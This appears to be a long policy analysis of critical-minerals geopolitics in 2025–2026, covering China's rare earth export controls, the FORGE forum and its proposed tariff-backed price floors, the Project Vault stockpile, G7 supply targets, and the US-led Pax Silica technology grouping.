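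Estimates of raw heavy rare earth exports differ in the periods and products they cover. Reuters calculates that exports of yttrium, dysprosium and terbium fell by about half in the year after the April 2025 controls. Evenett finds that worldwide exports of dysprosium metal rose almost fivefold, but from a very low base, from about 2.4 tonnes to 11.6. Evenett's figures also begin only after Busan and leave out oxides and other compounds, so the Reuters figure is the better guide for a buyer of oxides.

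Evenett finds that the United States received no yttrium metal in the six months after Busan. It still received some yttrium in other forms, but much less than before. CSIS reports 17 tons between April and December 2025, compared with 333 tons in the eight months before the controls. Reuters reported in February 2026 that some American aerospace companies had paused production for lack of yttrium.

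Silverado (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that in July 2026 world exports of dysprosium had returned to around their usual level but none went to the United States. This does not by itself prove that China was targeting the United States, which had imported only traces of raw dysprosium before the controls because it made few magnets. The lack of dysprosium matters more now that American companies are building magnet plants.

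A year after the Busan truce, American rare earth imports were nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, according to a CSIS analysis that Newsroom America (2026) summarises. Herndon predicted in *The Rare Earth Pause* that by November 2026 China's controls would not "hit anywhere near as hard" because the truce gave the United States time to prepare. The import figures provide little support for this prediction, although American demand may also have changed.

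### What ended the shortages

China's export licences ended the magnet shortage. Its magnet shipments recovered in June and July 2025, before any large new plant outside China could have replaced them. Most carmakers' stocks were too small to last through the shortage, and importing finished goods from third countries could not help factories that needed loose magnets.

The June deal's effect on the licences is harder to judge. Exports to the United States rose from 46 tonnes in May to a normal level in July, a recovery quick enough to suggest a political decision. But the 45-working-day limit on the first applications also ran out in mid-June, and exports to other countries recovered too, so some of the improvement would probably have come without a deal. Europe obtained its own fast-track arrangement in July, and had already taken about 43% of China's rare earth shipments in June, according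 to ICAS.

Most of the October rules had not yet taken effect when the Busan truce was reached, so the truce removed a threat but did not end existing shortages. Third countries kept American buyers supplied with antimony, gallium and germanium, at higher prices. The shortages of yttrium and terbium continue. David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue told Reuters in May 2026 that fully replacing China was years away and that the situation would probably get worse first.

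### Is the threat overstated?

China says its controls protect national security and meet its obligations to stop weapons from spreading. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Commerce Ministry, who says clear signals also help companies prepare for changes in supply. The security argument has some basis, because rare earths go into missiles, radar and fighter aircraft, and Western governments use the same reasoning to justify their chip controls. But it does not explain why China's controls often followed a Western measure by a few days, or why Beijing paused some in return for trade concessions.

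In *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, published in October 2026 by the conservative American energy group C3 Solutions, David Kemp makes the fullest case that the West exaggerates the danger. He argues that China came to dominate refining through specialisation, domestic industrial policy and a Western retreat from polluting industries, and that there is little evidence of a plan to coerce other countries. He adds that China's controls have overwhelmingly been responses to restrictions by the United States and its allies. He also thinks that China would lose the benefits it built the industry to gain if it cut off customers, which probably limits how far it will go.

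Kemp's point about timing fits all four main rounds, though a control can be both a reply and a means of coercion. His point about cost is weaker. A total embargo would be expensive for China, but licensing lets it withhold small quantities from chosen buyers and sell to everyone else. In the six months after Busan, it exported a quarter more magnets than usual, while the United States got fewer.

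Another argument is that export controls defeat themselves because they lead buyers to seek other suppliers. Japan did this after 2010, and CSIS says the 2025 controls backfired by prompting new cooperation to build supply chains outside China.

How well China's export controls work depends on the material. The United States takes about 64% of China's exports of lanthanum oxide, which oil refineries use in catalysts, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. It sells for about $1 a kilogram, too little for most producers outside China to cover their costs. China has not restricted it. If it did, the price would rise, and mines elsewhere that already dig up lanthanum along with neodymium would have a reason to separate and sell it. Heavy rare earths such as yttrium are scarcer in most of those mines, and yttrium was still in short supply in October 2026, eighteen months after the controls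 began.

The argument that the threat is overstated is weakest on timing. Buyers may well escape China's controls within ten years, but a carmaker with a week's stock cannot wait that long. In October 2025 the United States gave up its subsidiaries rule within three weeks of China announcing new controls, before most of them had taken effect.

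## From the Minerals Security Partnership to FORGE

The United States and its partners launched the Minerals Security Partnership in June 2022 to guard against mineral shortages, a year before China began its export controls by requiring licences for gallium and germanium. The partnership played no visible part in ending the magnet shortage of 2025, and in February 2026 the United States replaced it with the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE). American officials also began to press for a common minimum price that members would enforce with tariffs, which the partnership had never attempted.

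### A partnership without its own money

The partnership's 14 countries and the European Union wanted companies to build mines, refineries and recycling plants outside China. The Biden administration called this "friend-shoring". Member governments put forward projects, checked them against environmental, social and governance standards, and looked for lenders and buyers for those that passed.

The partnership had no investment fund, so money had to come from private investors or from members' own institutions, mainly development banks and export credit agencies, which lend to or insure companies doing business abroad. In 2024, members added a finance network that brought these institutions together.

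This makes the partnership's results hard to count. If an American development bank lent to a graphite mine on the partnership's list, it might have done so anyway. There seems to be no public total of the money the partnership raised or the tonnes its projects produced. In its August 2026 brief, Resources for the Future criticises the partnership and the EU's Critical Raw Materials Act together for lacking a clear road map, and thinks slow projects and unclear financing limited what they could do.

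The partnership also could not help a plant once it was running. A loan pays to build a refinery, but it doesn't help when the price of the metal falls below the cost of making it. Finland was a member, yet the parent company of a Finnish cobalt project went bankrupt in 2025 because cobalt was so cheap. The next grouping focused mainly on price supports.

### The ministerial and the new forum

On 4 February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio hosted ministers and officials from more than 50 countries in Washington and launched FORGE. Vice President JD Vance proposed a "preferential trading zone" whose members would use adjustable tariffs to uphold reference prices for minerals at each stage of production. The administration also promoted Project Vault, a $12 billion American stockpile.

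Far more countries attended the meeting than joined the forum. *Mapping U.S. Critical Mineral International Agreements* (Rooper, 2026) lists 14 countries and the EU as FORGE members, the same number as in the old partnership. The guide comes from the Climate Leadership Council, a US policy group that favours a trading bloc for minerals. The list does not include the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, or Indonesia, which mines most of the world's nickel. South Korea, which had chaired the partnership, also chaired FORGE until the United States took over in July, according to IANS's *US takes over from S. Korea as chair of 'FORGE' critical minerals* (2026).

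In July FORGE published its principles and set up two working groups. One looks for investors for mines, refineries and recycling plants and keeps a shared register of priority projects, much as the partnership did. The other coordinates policy and information, and members could use it to work out a price mechanism. FORGE makes decisions by consensus. In June the US House of Representatives passed the DOMINANCE Act, which would write American participation into law.

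The United States has meanwhile signed many agreements with one or a few partners at a time. The table gives examples from Rooper's guide.

| Partners | Date | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Australia; Japan | October 2025 | Financial support for projects within six months, possible price floors, joint response to shortages |
| Malaysia; Thailand | October 2025 | American investors get an early chance to buy mineral assets that come up for sale |
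| Democratic Republic of Congo | December 2025 | The same right for American and allied investors, and stable tax rules for ten years |
| Mexico; Japan; EU | February to April 2026 | Talks on tariff-enforced price floors as the basis for a binding agreement |
| Japan, Australia and India (the Quad) | May 2026 | Up to $20 billion in public and private support |

None of these binds the signatories. By June 2026, governments had announced more than 50 minerals agreements in 18 months (Jamasmie, 2026, *Critical minerals diplomacy surges, but few deals have teeth*). Members' promises to each other can be equally loose. Stéphane Dion, a former Canadian foreign minister, complained that at EU-Canada summits both sides talk about critical minerals and then "the money does not come" (Forward, 2026, *EU-Canada rhetoric on critical minerals exceeds firm commitments*).

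The State Department runs FORGE and most of the cooperation agreements. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) is pursuing a separate, legally enforceable agreement among several countries with a common price mechanism, according to the law firm White & Case's *Trump administration seeks public input for proposed critical minerals trade agreement*. Japan, the EU and Mexico were the first to express interest.

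The trade office announced its action plan with Japan on 19 March and the one with the EU on 24 April. USTR (2026) described the European plan as the main channel for reaching a binding agreement, but the plan commits the two sides only to discussing whether coordinated measures such as price floors are feasible. Resources for the Future points out that neither plan mentions FORGE. A country can therefore belong to FORGE without accepting a price floor, and could presumably accept one without joining.

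### How the border price floor would work

Suppose members set a reference price of $110 a kilogram for the magnet material NdPr, and imports arrive at $70. Each member adds a tariff of $40. If the import price rises to $100, the tariff falls to $10, and above $110 there is no tariff. A refinery inside the bloc can then count on selling at $110 or more, if it finds buyers.

The 1976 oil floor relied on a similar border charge. But most buyers burn oil, while manufacturers build minerals into products that compete with foreign ones. The tariff adds $12 to the cost of a kilogram of magnet that is 30% NdPr by weight. The table assumes that all other costs are $30 a kilogram everywhere.

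| Cost per kilogram of magnet | Maker outside the bloc | Maker inside the bloc |
|---|---|---|
| NdPr | $21 | $33 |
| Everything else | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $51 | $63 |

A car company inside the bloc would buy the $51 magnet. Members' refineries would then have a guaranteed price but few magnet makers to sell to. To prevent this, members would also have to charge $12 on each kilogram of imported magnet.

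Motor makers would then ask for a tariff too, because a motor with 1.5 kilograms of magnets costs $18 more to make inside the bloc. That difference is too small to matter to most car buyers, so members can stop extending tariffs somewhere between the magnet and the car. Customs officers would still need to know how much NdPr is in each imported product the tariffs cover.

Members must also decide who pays. In another invented case, the bloc uses 10,000 tonnes of NdPr a year, refining 4,000 itself and importing 6,000. Instead of a tariff, a subsidy could pay members' refineries the missing $40 directly.

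| Yearly effect | Tariff | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of NdPr | Pay $400 million more | No change |
| Members' governments | Collect $240 million | Pay $160 million |
| Members' refineries | Receive $160 million more | Receive $160 million more |

The refineries receive the same amount under the tariff as under the subsidy. Under the tariff, magnet makers pay that full amount plus $240 million in government revenue, which governments could return to them. Under the subsidy, taxpayers pay, and magnet makers can still buy at $70 and compete with foreign rivals.

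Resources for the Future's *Critical Mineral Policies for Supply Chain Diversification and Price Hedging* describes advantages of both tariffs and subsidies. A tariff puts the cost on the industries that benefit from secure supply and gives every investor the same price signal. Subsidies are harder to coordinate and add to the tax burden, but they are a less obvious target for retaliation and do not raise manufacturers' costs. The brief suggests that members could start with limited subsidies for minerals that China dominates and that few companies trade.

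China could respond to a tariff in at least two ways. It could offer its surplus metal more cheaply to countries outside the bloc, which would make membership less attractive. It could also shut some refineries and let the world price rise to $110. The tariff would then fall to zero, and Chinese sellers would collect the $240 million a year that had been going to members' governments. Members' refineries would still get $110, but the price floor would benefit China's industry too.

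For the heavy rare earths that members lack most, a price floor would have little immediate effect. Their prices outside China are already high, so the main risk to a new refinery is that China will relax its controls and the price will collapse. A floor would protect against that, but its value would depend on whether investors believed governments would still charge the tariff when cheap metal was available again.

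### The contract with MP Materials

The United States guaranteed a price at home without waiting for its allies. The Defense Department's 2025 contract with MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, set a ten-year floor of $110 for NdPr. The department also agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred shares and backed long-term sales of its magnets. JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion in financing. Japan's 2026 contract with Lynas has the same $110 floor.

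If the company produced a hypothetical 3,000 tonnes in a year and the market price were $70, the floor would cost taxpayers $120 million. The market price would not change, so magnet makers elsewhere in the country would pay no more. The government can carry out the contract without allies' cooperation or customs inspections.

The drawback is that it protects only one producer. A competing American refinery with lower costs but no such contract would have to sell at $70, and the government has to choose a company for each new contract. A price floor at the border protects every refinery in the bloc without anyone having to choose among them. Resources for the Future sees the Japanese contract as an early example of how FORGE could combine state finance, committed buyers and price support.

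### Why members might break a common floor

Some invented figures show why Resources for the Future compares a common price floor to a prisoner's dilemma.

Countries A and B each buy 5,000 tonnes of NdPr a year from refineries in a third member. The floor makes each pay an extra $40 a kilogram, or $200 million a year. Each country's purchases help keep the refineries open, which is worth $150 million a year in security to A and the same to B. If both keep the floor, each gets $300 million of security for $200 million. The table shows each country's gain or loss.

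| | B keeps the floor | B buys at $70 |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the floor** | A gains $100 million, B gains $100 million | A loses $50 million, B gains $150 million |
| **A buys at $70** | A gains $150 million, B loses $50 million | No gain for either |

If B keeps the floor, A can raise its gain from $100 million to $150 million by breaking it. If B breaks the floor, A can avoid a $50 million loss by doing the same. B is in the same position, so both are likely to buy at $70, and the refineries close.

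Cooperation is easier when countries deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose B gives up the floor for good once it discovers that A has broken it. A gains an extra $50 million in each year that B fails to notice, then loses $100 million in every later year. If B notices after one year, A loses money overall by cheating. But if B takes ten years to notice, A gains $500 million before it loses anything, and a government that expects to leave office before then may not care about the later losses.

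Violations are hard to detect quickly. Members can read each other's published tariffs, but they cannot easily check whether customs officers collect them. A trader could declare Chinese metal as Vietnamese as easily as Toshiba Machine disguised its exports under CoCom. Members can also get around the price floor openly, by subsidising their own refineries to win business from other members. Resources for the Future recommends transparency rules and penalties, but does not see how members could impose penalties on sovereign governments.

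The dilemma depends on how much a country values its own purchases. If A's purchases gave A $250 million of security instead of $150 million, A would gain from keeping the floor whatever B did. Japan seems to see Lynas this way, since it has supported the company since 2011 without asking an ally to share the cost. The members most likely to abandon a common floor would be those that have never had their supply cut off and expect others to keep the refineries open.

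### The disputes of June 2026

When the G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026, they disagreed about most of these design questions. Payne and Scheyder (2026), in *Trump’s critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry*, a Reuters report, describe European concerns about who would pay the higher price, how far down the supply chain support should go and who would run the system. The Europeans wanted time to study the effects, while the Americans wanted quick deals. American companies also disagreed. More than 230 miners, refiners, mineral users and other parties sent the trade office divided views on what it should ask of allies.

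The sharpest disagreement was over how to set the reference price. The administration planned to use OPEN, an AI pricing program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OPEN estimates what a metal should cost from labour, processing and other expenses, leaving out the effects of what Washington regards as Chinese manipulation. European governments objected that using it would give the United States too much say over the bloc's prices.

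In a bloc that uses 10,000 tonnes of NdPr a year, a reference price of $130 per kilogram instead of $110 would cost buyers another $200 million a year. Resources for the Future expects governments to set reference prices too high, because companies know their costs better than governments do and mining firms have political influence in some countries.

Nicola Beer, who oversees minerals financing at the European Investment Bank, told Reuters that Europe would do better with an index of real deals in the European market. EIT RawMaterials, an EU-funded agency, is working on such indexes with the trading platform Metalshub. They would be harder for one government to steer, but because they record what buyers pay now, they would also be low if those buyers could get cheap Chinese metal. An index could replace the Chinese price as a benchmark for contracts, but it could not by itself set a price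 floor to ensure that a new refinery can cover its costs.

Canada and France wanted the G7 to lead the trading bloc. France also proposed a permanent secretariat at the IEA or the OECD, so that work would continue when the G7 presidency changed hands. Washington was reluctant. It preferred to make binding agreements with one partner at a time and add countries later.

Separate deals are faster to negotiate and give the United States more bargaining power in each one, but they could leave price floors that differ between markets. If the floor were $110 in the United States and $90 in the EU, European magnet makers would have a $6 cost advantage on each kilogram of magnet, and Washington would have to put a tariff on an ally's magnets or accept the competition.

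According to Payne and Scheyder, Washington meant to offer Japan and the EU binding agreements by the end of June, covering five to ten minerals. The candidates included heavy rare earths, antimony, graphite and tungsten. In late August the trade office was still reviewing public comments. By early December 2026, there was no evidence that Japan or the EU had signed an agreement.

### Project Vault

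The stockpile has moved faster than the price floor because Washington can build it alone. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), a government lender, approved a loan of up to $10 billion to VaultCo, a private company that will buy minerals and store them in the United States. Private investors are to add about $2 billion. EXIM's *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?* describes the project as a partnership between manufacturers and private investors that should earn taxpayers a return.

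Manufacturers choose what the reserve holds. A company asks for a quantity of a mineral and agrees on a price at which it may later withdraw the mineral. It pays a commitment fee, storage costs, and interest on the money VaultCo spends. Resources for the Future compares this to a call option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price.

If a company reserves 50 tonnes at $200 a kilogram, VaultCo spends $10 million. If the price rises to $500, the company can get the metal from VaultCo for $10 million instead of paying $25 million on the market. If the price falls to $120, the company would rather buy elsewhere for $6 million and lose only its fees. VaultCo would then hold metal worth $4 million less than it paid, unless the contract obliged the company to take it. Taxpayers' return therefore depends heavily on whether the contract includes that obligation.

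VaultCo named Brett Lambert, a defence industry specialist, as its executive chairman in July. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that in September the trading companies Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion to buying and storing minerals. *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that in October VaultCo was preparing $1 billion of loans to manufacturers.

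For rare earths, at least, obtaining the metal is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for it. By the IEA's estimate, running a year's reserve of magnet rare earths for every exposed country would cost a small fraction of Vault's capital. According to CSIS's *Project Vault*, VaultCo has no geographic restrictions and may buy from China where no other source exists on a commercial scale. But Beijing has reason to refuse export licences for a reserve that would weaken its controls.

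If VaultCo buys scarce metal elsewhere, it competes with the manufacturers it is meant to help. Defence companies warned of this in October, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). The Pentagon has its own plan, FORTRESS America, for domestic reserves of minerals, fuel and munitions. Lin (2026), in *'On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War'*, uses a $2 billion tungsten deal to show why filling these reserves will take years.

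VaultCo's private status has also drawn criticism. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, asked who was supervising the trading firms that do the buying, according to E&E News' *Trump's mineral stockpile takes shape*. An independent company manages the mineral stockpile, whereas the Energy Department manages the country's oil reserve.

A price floor would make the reserve more expensive to fill. With a tariff of $40 per kilogram, 1,000 tonnes of imported NdPr would cost VaultCo an extra $40 million. Resources for the Future suggests returning the tariff revenue on these purchases to the reserve. Many processed minerals also have short shelf lives, so VaultCo would have to keep selling and replacing part of its stock. The institute thinks Vault is worth having only if manufacturers will pay its full cost. But manufacturers do not bear all the harm of a shortage, which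 is an argument for some public money.

The reserve is for manufacturers in the United States. An allied car maker without American plants has no claim on it, unlike an IEA member in an oil emergency. Resources for the Future suggests opening it to foreign companies or having other governments copy it.

### How much refining members plan to add

Price floors and stockpiles give countries time to build new refineries, so it matters how many are coming. In its August brief, Resources for the Future counted cobalt and dysprosium projects in countries that attended the February ministerial, whether or not they had joined FORGE.

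The planned projects would refine 37,000 to 40,000 tonnes of cobalt, less than a quarter of the 175,000 tonnes China refined in 2024. Refineries outside China made about 47,000 tonnes that year, so the projects would raise output outside China by around 80%, to between 84,000 and 87,000 tonnes. If China's output stayed the same, its share of the world total would fall from 79% to about 67%.

Some of this is unlikely to happen. Several projects are still at the feasibility stage, and the list includes the Finnish one whose parent company went bankrupt. The total also mixes cobalt metal with cobalt sulfate, a battery chemical. A tonne of the usual form of sulfate contains only about 210 kilograms of cobalt, so the amount of cobalt added could be much smaller than the total. The refineries would also need raw material, most of it from Congo, where Chinese companies own many of the largest mines.

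Even so, Electra's plant in Canada would be North America's first cobalt sulfate refinery, and the Kwinana refinery would be Australia's first dedicated cobalt refinery to make battery-grade sulfate.

For dysprosium, the brief found planned output of about 11,000 tonnes, but this figure includes the other heavy rare earths that the plants would produce. It therefore can't be compared directly with the hundreds of tonnes of dysprosium Japan uses in a year. The projects would supply 1,100 tonnes if dysprosium were a tenth of the total, and 550 if it were a twentieth. Without a breakdown by element, no one can calculate what share of members' dysprosium needs the plants would meet.

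Governments are paying for much of this capacity. Australia is funding the mining company Iluka's Eneabba refinery, which will be the country's first fully integrated rare earths refinery. The European Commission expects one processing project, Caremag, to meet half of Europe's heavy rare earth needs by 2030. The EU also wants to cut permitting for its strategic projects to 27 months, down from between five and ten years. These decisions came from national or EU programmes, and the plants would probably go ahead without FORGE. FORGE could help by steering members towards different minerals, since no member can refine everything and a single dysprosium plant running at full capacity would be better than two running at half.

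### The G7 target

At Évian, the G7 leaders set a target for their countries to depend on any single outside supplier for less than 60% of their rare earths and magnets by 2030. They also agreed to align their stockpiling and set up a monitoring platform under the IEA, according to Francis (2026) in *G7 Acts on Critical Minerals as China Tightens Grip*.

For magnets, the target means that at least 40% of supply must come from outside China within four years. The IEA forecasts that all countries outside China will together provide under 20% of supply in 2035. The G7 could outbid other countries for that supply, but its members would still need new capacity to be built much faster than companies have announced so far.

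The target would be easier to reach for rare earths as a group, but it could mislead. Japan got below 60% in 2020 but still relied on China for its heavy rare earths five years later. Light rare earths make up most of the tonnage, so a country can meet a target based on total weight while buying all its dysprosium and yttrium from China. The G7 would learn more from a separate figure for each element.

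### What producer countries get

Most of the members' plans assume that poorer countries will keep selling them ore. *Critical minerals agreements* (Cotula, Bulman and colleagues, 2026), published by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a London research organisation, examines the terms these countries get. It maps 114 agreements from 2021 to 2026 and studies 29 closely, including their provisions on investment, purchases, local processing, revenue, skills and the environment. Cotula, Bulman and colleagues see a risk that the agreements put large economies' supply security ahead of producers' development and of social and environmental protection. Governments have kept about half of the agreements secret, according to IIED's *Scramble for critical minerals sees uneven protections for nature and human rights*.

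In its agreement with the United States, for example, Congo promised to change its mining laws, give American investors tax incentives and offer American and allied investors an early chance to buy mineral assets. In return, Washington agreed to give Congolese projects priority for public finance and to help with mapping, local processing and the regulation of small-scale mining. The American promises depend on later decisions about individual projects, while the legal changes would bind Congo from the start. Belgium got little of the commercial benefit it was promised in a 1944 agreement on uranium from the same territory.

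Cotula (2026), in *Producer countries and critical minerals diplomacy*, argues that signing one agreement at a time weakens producer countries, because each negotiates alone with a much larger economy. He wants them to bargain in groups, perhaps through the African Continental Free Trade Area. Many of the agreements are memoranda of understanding, which parliaments do not have to ratify, so they escape the scrutiny a treaty would get. World Trade Organization rules and investment treaties limit what producers can demand of foreign companies, such as processing ore locally.

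Producing countries have some power of their own. Indonesia has pushed companies to refine nickel there, and Congo restricted cobalt exports when prices were low. Both measures can hurt buyers in FORGE countries as well as in China. A Finnish or Canadian cobalt refinery with a guaranteed price would still have to stop if Congo withheld its ore, and neither FORGE nor the proposed price floor gives Congo much reason to keep exporting.

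## Pax Silica, 2025–2026

The State Department formed Pax Silica less than two months before it launched FORGE. Pax Silica covers chips, energy, data centres, AI models and shipping as well as minerals. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, organises it. The grouping grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 25 by August 2026, partly because signing commits a government to little.

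### What the signatories promised

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the short founding declaration in full. The signatories "encourage efforts" to work together on software, AI models, networks, chips, manufacturing, transport, refining and energy. They want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to protect private investors from dumping and state-backed overcapacity. They also acknowledge that they should coordinate how they enforce their own rules for keeping sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The declaration does not name China.

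The declaration leaves out most of what the older groupings relied on. It contains no list of goods, budget, shared stockpile or duty to help a member whose supplies fail. Signatories accept no common export controls. They give each other no tariff preferences, so Pax Silica is not a trade bloc. CoCom also lacked a treaty, but its members at least agreed on lists of goods. Martina's Reuters report, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), describes the framework as non-binding. *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls it a declaration of intent that brings no new semiconductor policies.

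A milder version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, posted on a Lithuanian government website, refers to "excessive" dependencies instead of coercive ones. It omits the references to third countries and to countries or entities of concern, along with a tribute to President Trump. Enewstime's *AI Dominance Push* was quoting the milder phrase by 20 February 2026, the day India signed. It is unclear which governments signed which text, but a government that trades heavily with China would find the milder one easier to defend in Beijing.

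In both versions, the main benefit is that signatories will "endeavour" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan to ration exports of advanced AI chips by country, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. It adds that Washington has not yet attached licensing requirements to the offer.

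That offer soon looked less secure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US nationals, according to Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026), in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*. The order shut out users in allied countries as well as in China until the department lifted it. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty, meaning control over its own technology. The EU still signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June.

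### From seven signatories to 25

The first seven signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. Several early reports also list the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both attended the launch, but Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau did not announce the Netherlands as a new signatory until June 2026.

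India was conspicuously absent from the launch. At its later signing in New Delhi, Helberg spoke of friends and allies "forced to choose between their sovereignty and their prosperity", according to ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that the UAE and Qatar were also members by the grouping's second summit, in Washington that June. Germany and Argentina joined around the time of the summit, as did Kazakhstan and Italy, whose accession Vargas (2026) reported in *The Chip Enclosure*. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as helping European business and the EU's technological sovereignty.

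South Korea signed Pax Silica early, even though its chip sales to China had made it the most reluctant of the four governments in the proposed Chip 4 grouping. Pax Silica probably worried Seoul less because it called for no action that would put those sales at risk.

The table sets out what the main members contribute and which important suppliers remain outside.

| Contribution | Main members | Important suppliers outside |
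|---|---|---|
| Chip-making tools | United States, Netherlands, Japan | None of comparable size |
| Chip design | United States, Britain, Israel | Taiwan, China |
| Memory chips | South Korea, United States | China, in standard memory |
| Chip fabrication | South Korea, and TSMC's plants in the United States and Japan | Taiwan |
| Packaging and assembly | Singapore, Philippines | Taiwan, Malaysia, Mexico |
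| Minerals | Australia, Kazakhstan, Chile | China, Indonesia |
| Capital and energy | UAE, Qatar, Singapore, Japan | Saudi Arabia |
| Ports | Singapore, UAE | China |

Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a short data post, lists Chile as a member of Pax Silica but not Indonesia. Chile mines more copper than any other country.

Members are strongest where the United States and its allies were already strong. Adding Kazakhstan and Chile brings in more ore, but not the rare earth refining that members lack. Lynas still separates its Australian ore in Malaysia, which is outside the grouping. Malaysia also has 13% of the world's contract chip packaging and testing, according to Wong and colleagues, and prefers to stay neutral. Its former trade minister said neutrality includes buying AI chips from both Nvidia and Huawei.

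The Gulf members offer investment funds and power for data centres. During their first year in the grouping, the war with Iran cut off most exports through the Strait of Hormuz. The grouping had no common plan for such a loss, and members that belong to the IEA used its oil stocks.

### Taiwan's position

Taiwan matters more to AI hardware than most of the signatories do, yet its status in the grouping is unclear. It attended the first summit as a guest, along with Canada, the EU and the OECD, and the Elcano institute still classes it as one. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the Observer Research Foundation's American branch counts it as a participant, alongside 24 countries and the EU. The ambiguity is probably because none of the seven founders has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

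For denial, Taiwan's status makes little practical difference, because American export rules already bind its chip makers.

If TSMC's revenue is spread in the same way as its capacity, at least 65% of the world's contract chip-making takes place in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade could cut members off from this supply even if Taiwan had signed every document. To prepare, members would need stocks of chips, agreed rules for sharing them or much more capacity elsewhere, and the declaration provides for none of these.

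### The projects

The State Department has announced a fund, a customs system, a training programme and an industrial zone. Bean supports the initiative, but he found few tangible outcomes and thought it needed investments, offtake agreements or construction by its first anniversary in December 2026.

The Pax Silica Fund is the largest commitment of public money. On 26 March the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million in foreign assistance for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and would work with Congress on the money. Bureaucracy Times, a little-known outlet, checked federal records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and could not establish that the department had spent any of it. The plan also involves much larger private and state investors, including Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala. Bean wanted these investors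 to produce "a few early wins".

Even if Congress provides the full sum, it will not cover much. Japan put the same amount into Lynas alone in 2011, and the company still nearly failed.

Pax Pass is the most original of the projects. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists it among the launches at the June summit, with $50 million in American assistance. It would start with cargo passing through Panama. The software would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, and use cryptography so that officials could check whether anyone had altered them. An AI system would estimate the risk of each shipment. Low-risk cargo from approved companies would clear customs faster, so inspectors could focus on the rest. Clearance would still depend on national customs laws.

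This is aimed at a real weakness, the diversion of goods through third countries, which undermined CoCom. Bean thinks real-time tracking could help governments enforce export controls on AI chips. But Panama is an odd place to start for that purpose, since the suspected routes for restricted goods going to China run mostly through Southeast Asia. Bean attributes the choice to the canal's importance and its closeness to the United States. A later phase would include India and Indonesia, although Indonesia has not joined Pax Silica. Smugglers could also avoid participating ports or become approved shippers.

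The department invited bids on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. The public notice allowed up to three awards of at most $50 million each but listed the programme's total funding as $0. Bean gives the cost as $50 billion, almost certainly an error for $50 million. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by 17 November that any company had won an award or started work. It also asks who would see the commercial data and how a company could challenge a wrong risk score.

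The Philippines has agreed to host a manufacturing and data hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, compares its area to 3,000 football fields, or about 4,000 acres if the fields are American. Bean's figure is ten times larger. The plans include chip packaging, mineral refining and factories that use AI, which would fill some gaps in the members' supply chain. When Bean wrote, the agreements with companies were not final.

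The hub has met more resistance than any other part of Pax Silica. More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Farmers, students and activists fear that the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The government estimates that the site could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. At 150 litres per person, that would supply 600,000 people.

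The Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University, is smaller and easier to deliver. Bean considers it one of the few notable results so far and would like it to reach more developing countries.

Washington is also using the grouping to sell American technology. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes "concierge" help for members that want to buy American AI, while the US export programme appears to exclude foreign sellers. In May a Democratic and a Republican senator prepared a bill to subsidise allied governments' purchases of American technology with a $500 million fund, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026). That is twice the sum planned for the Pax Silica Fund. Buying American AI may reduce a member's reliance on Chinese models, but it does not increase the supply of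 magnets or chips.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE signed a more specific text at a retreat in San Francisco. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

The ten signatories want to protect sensitive technologies, including materials, components and manufacturing know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. They also want to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them. They call for stronger enforcement of national rules on both, according to the State Department's summary in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

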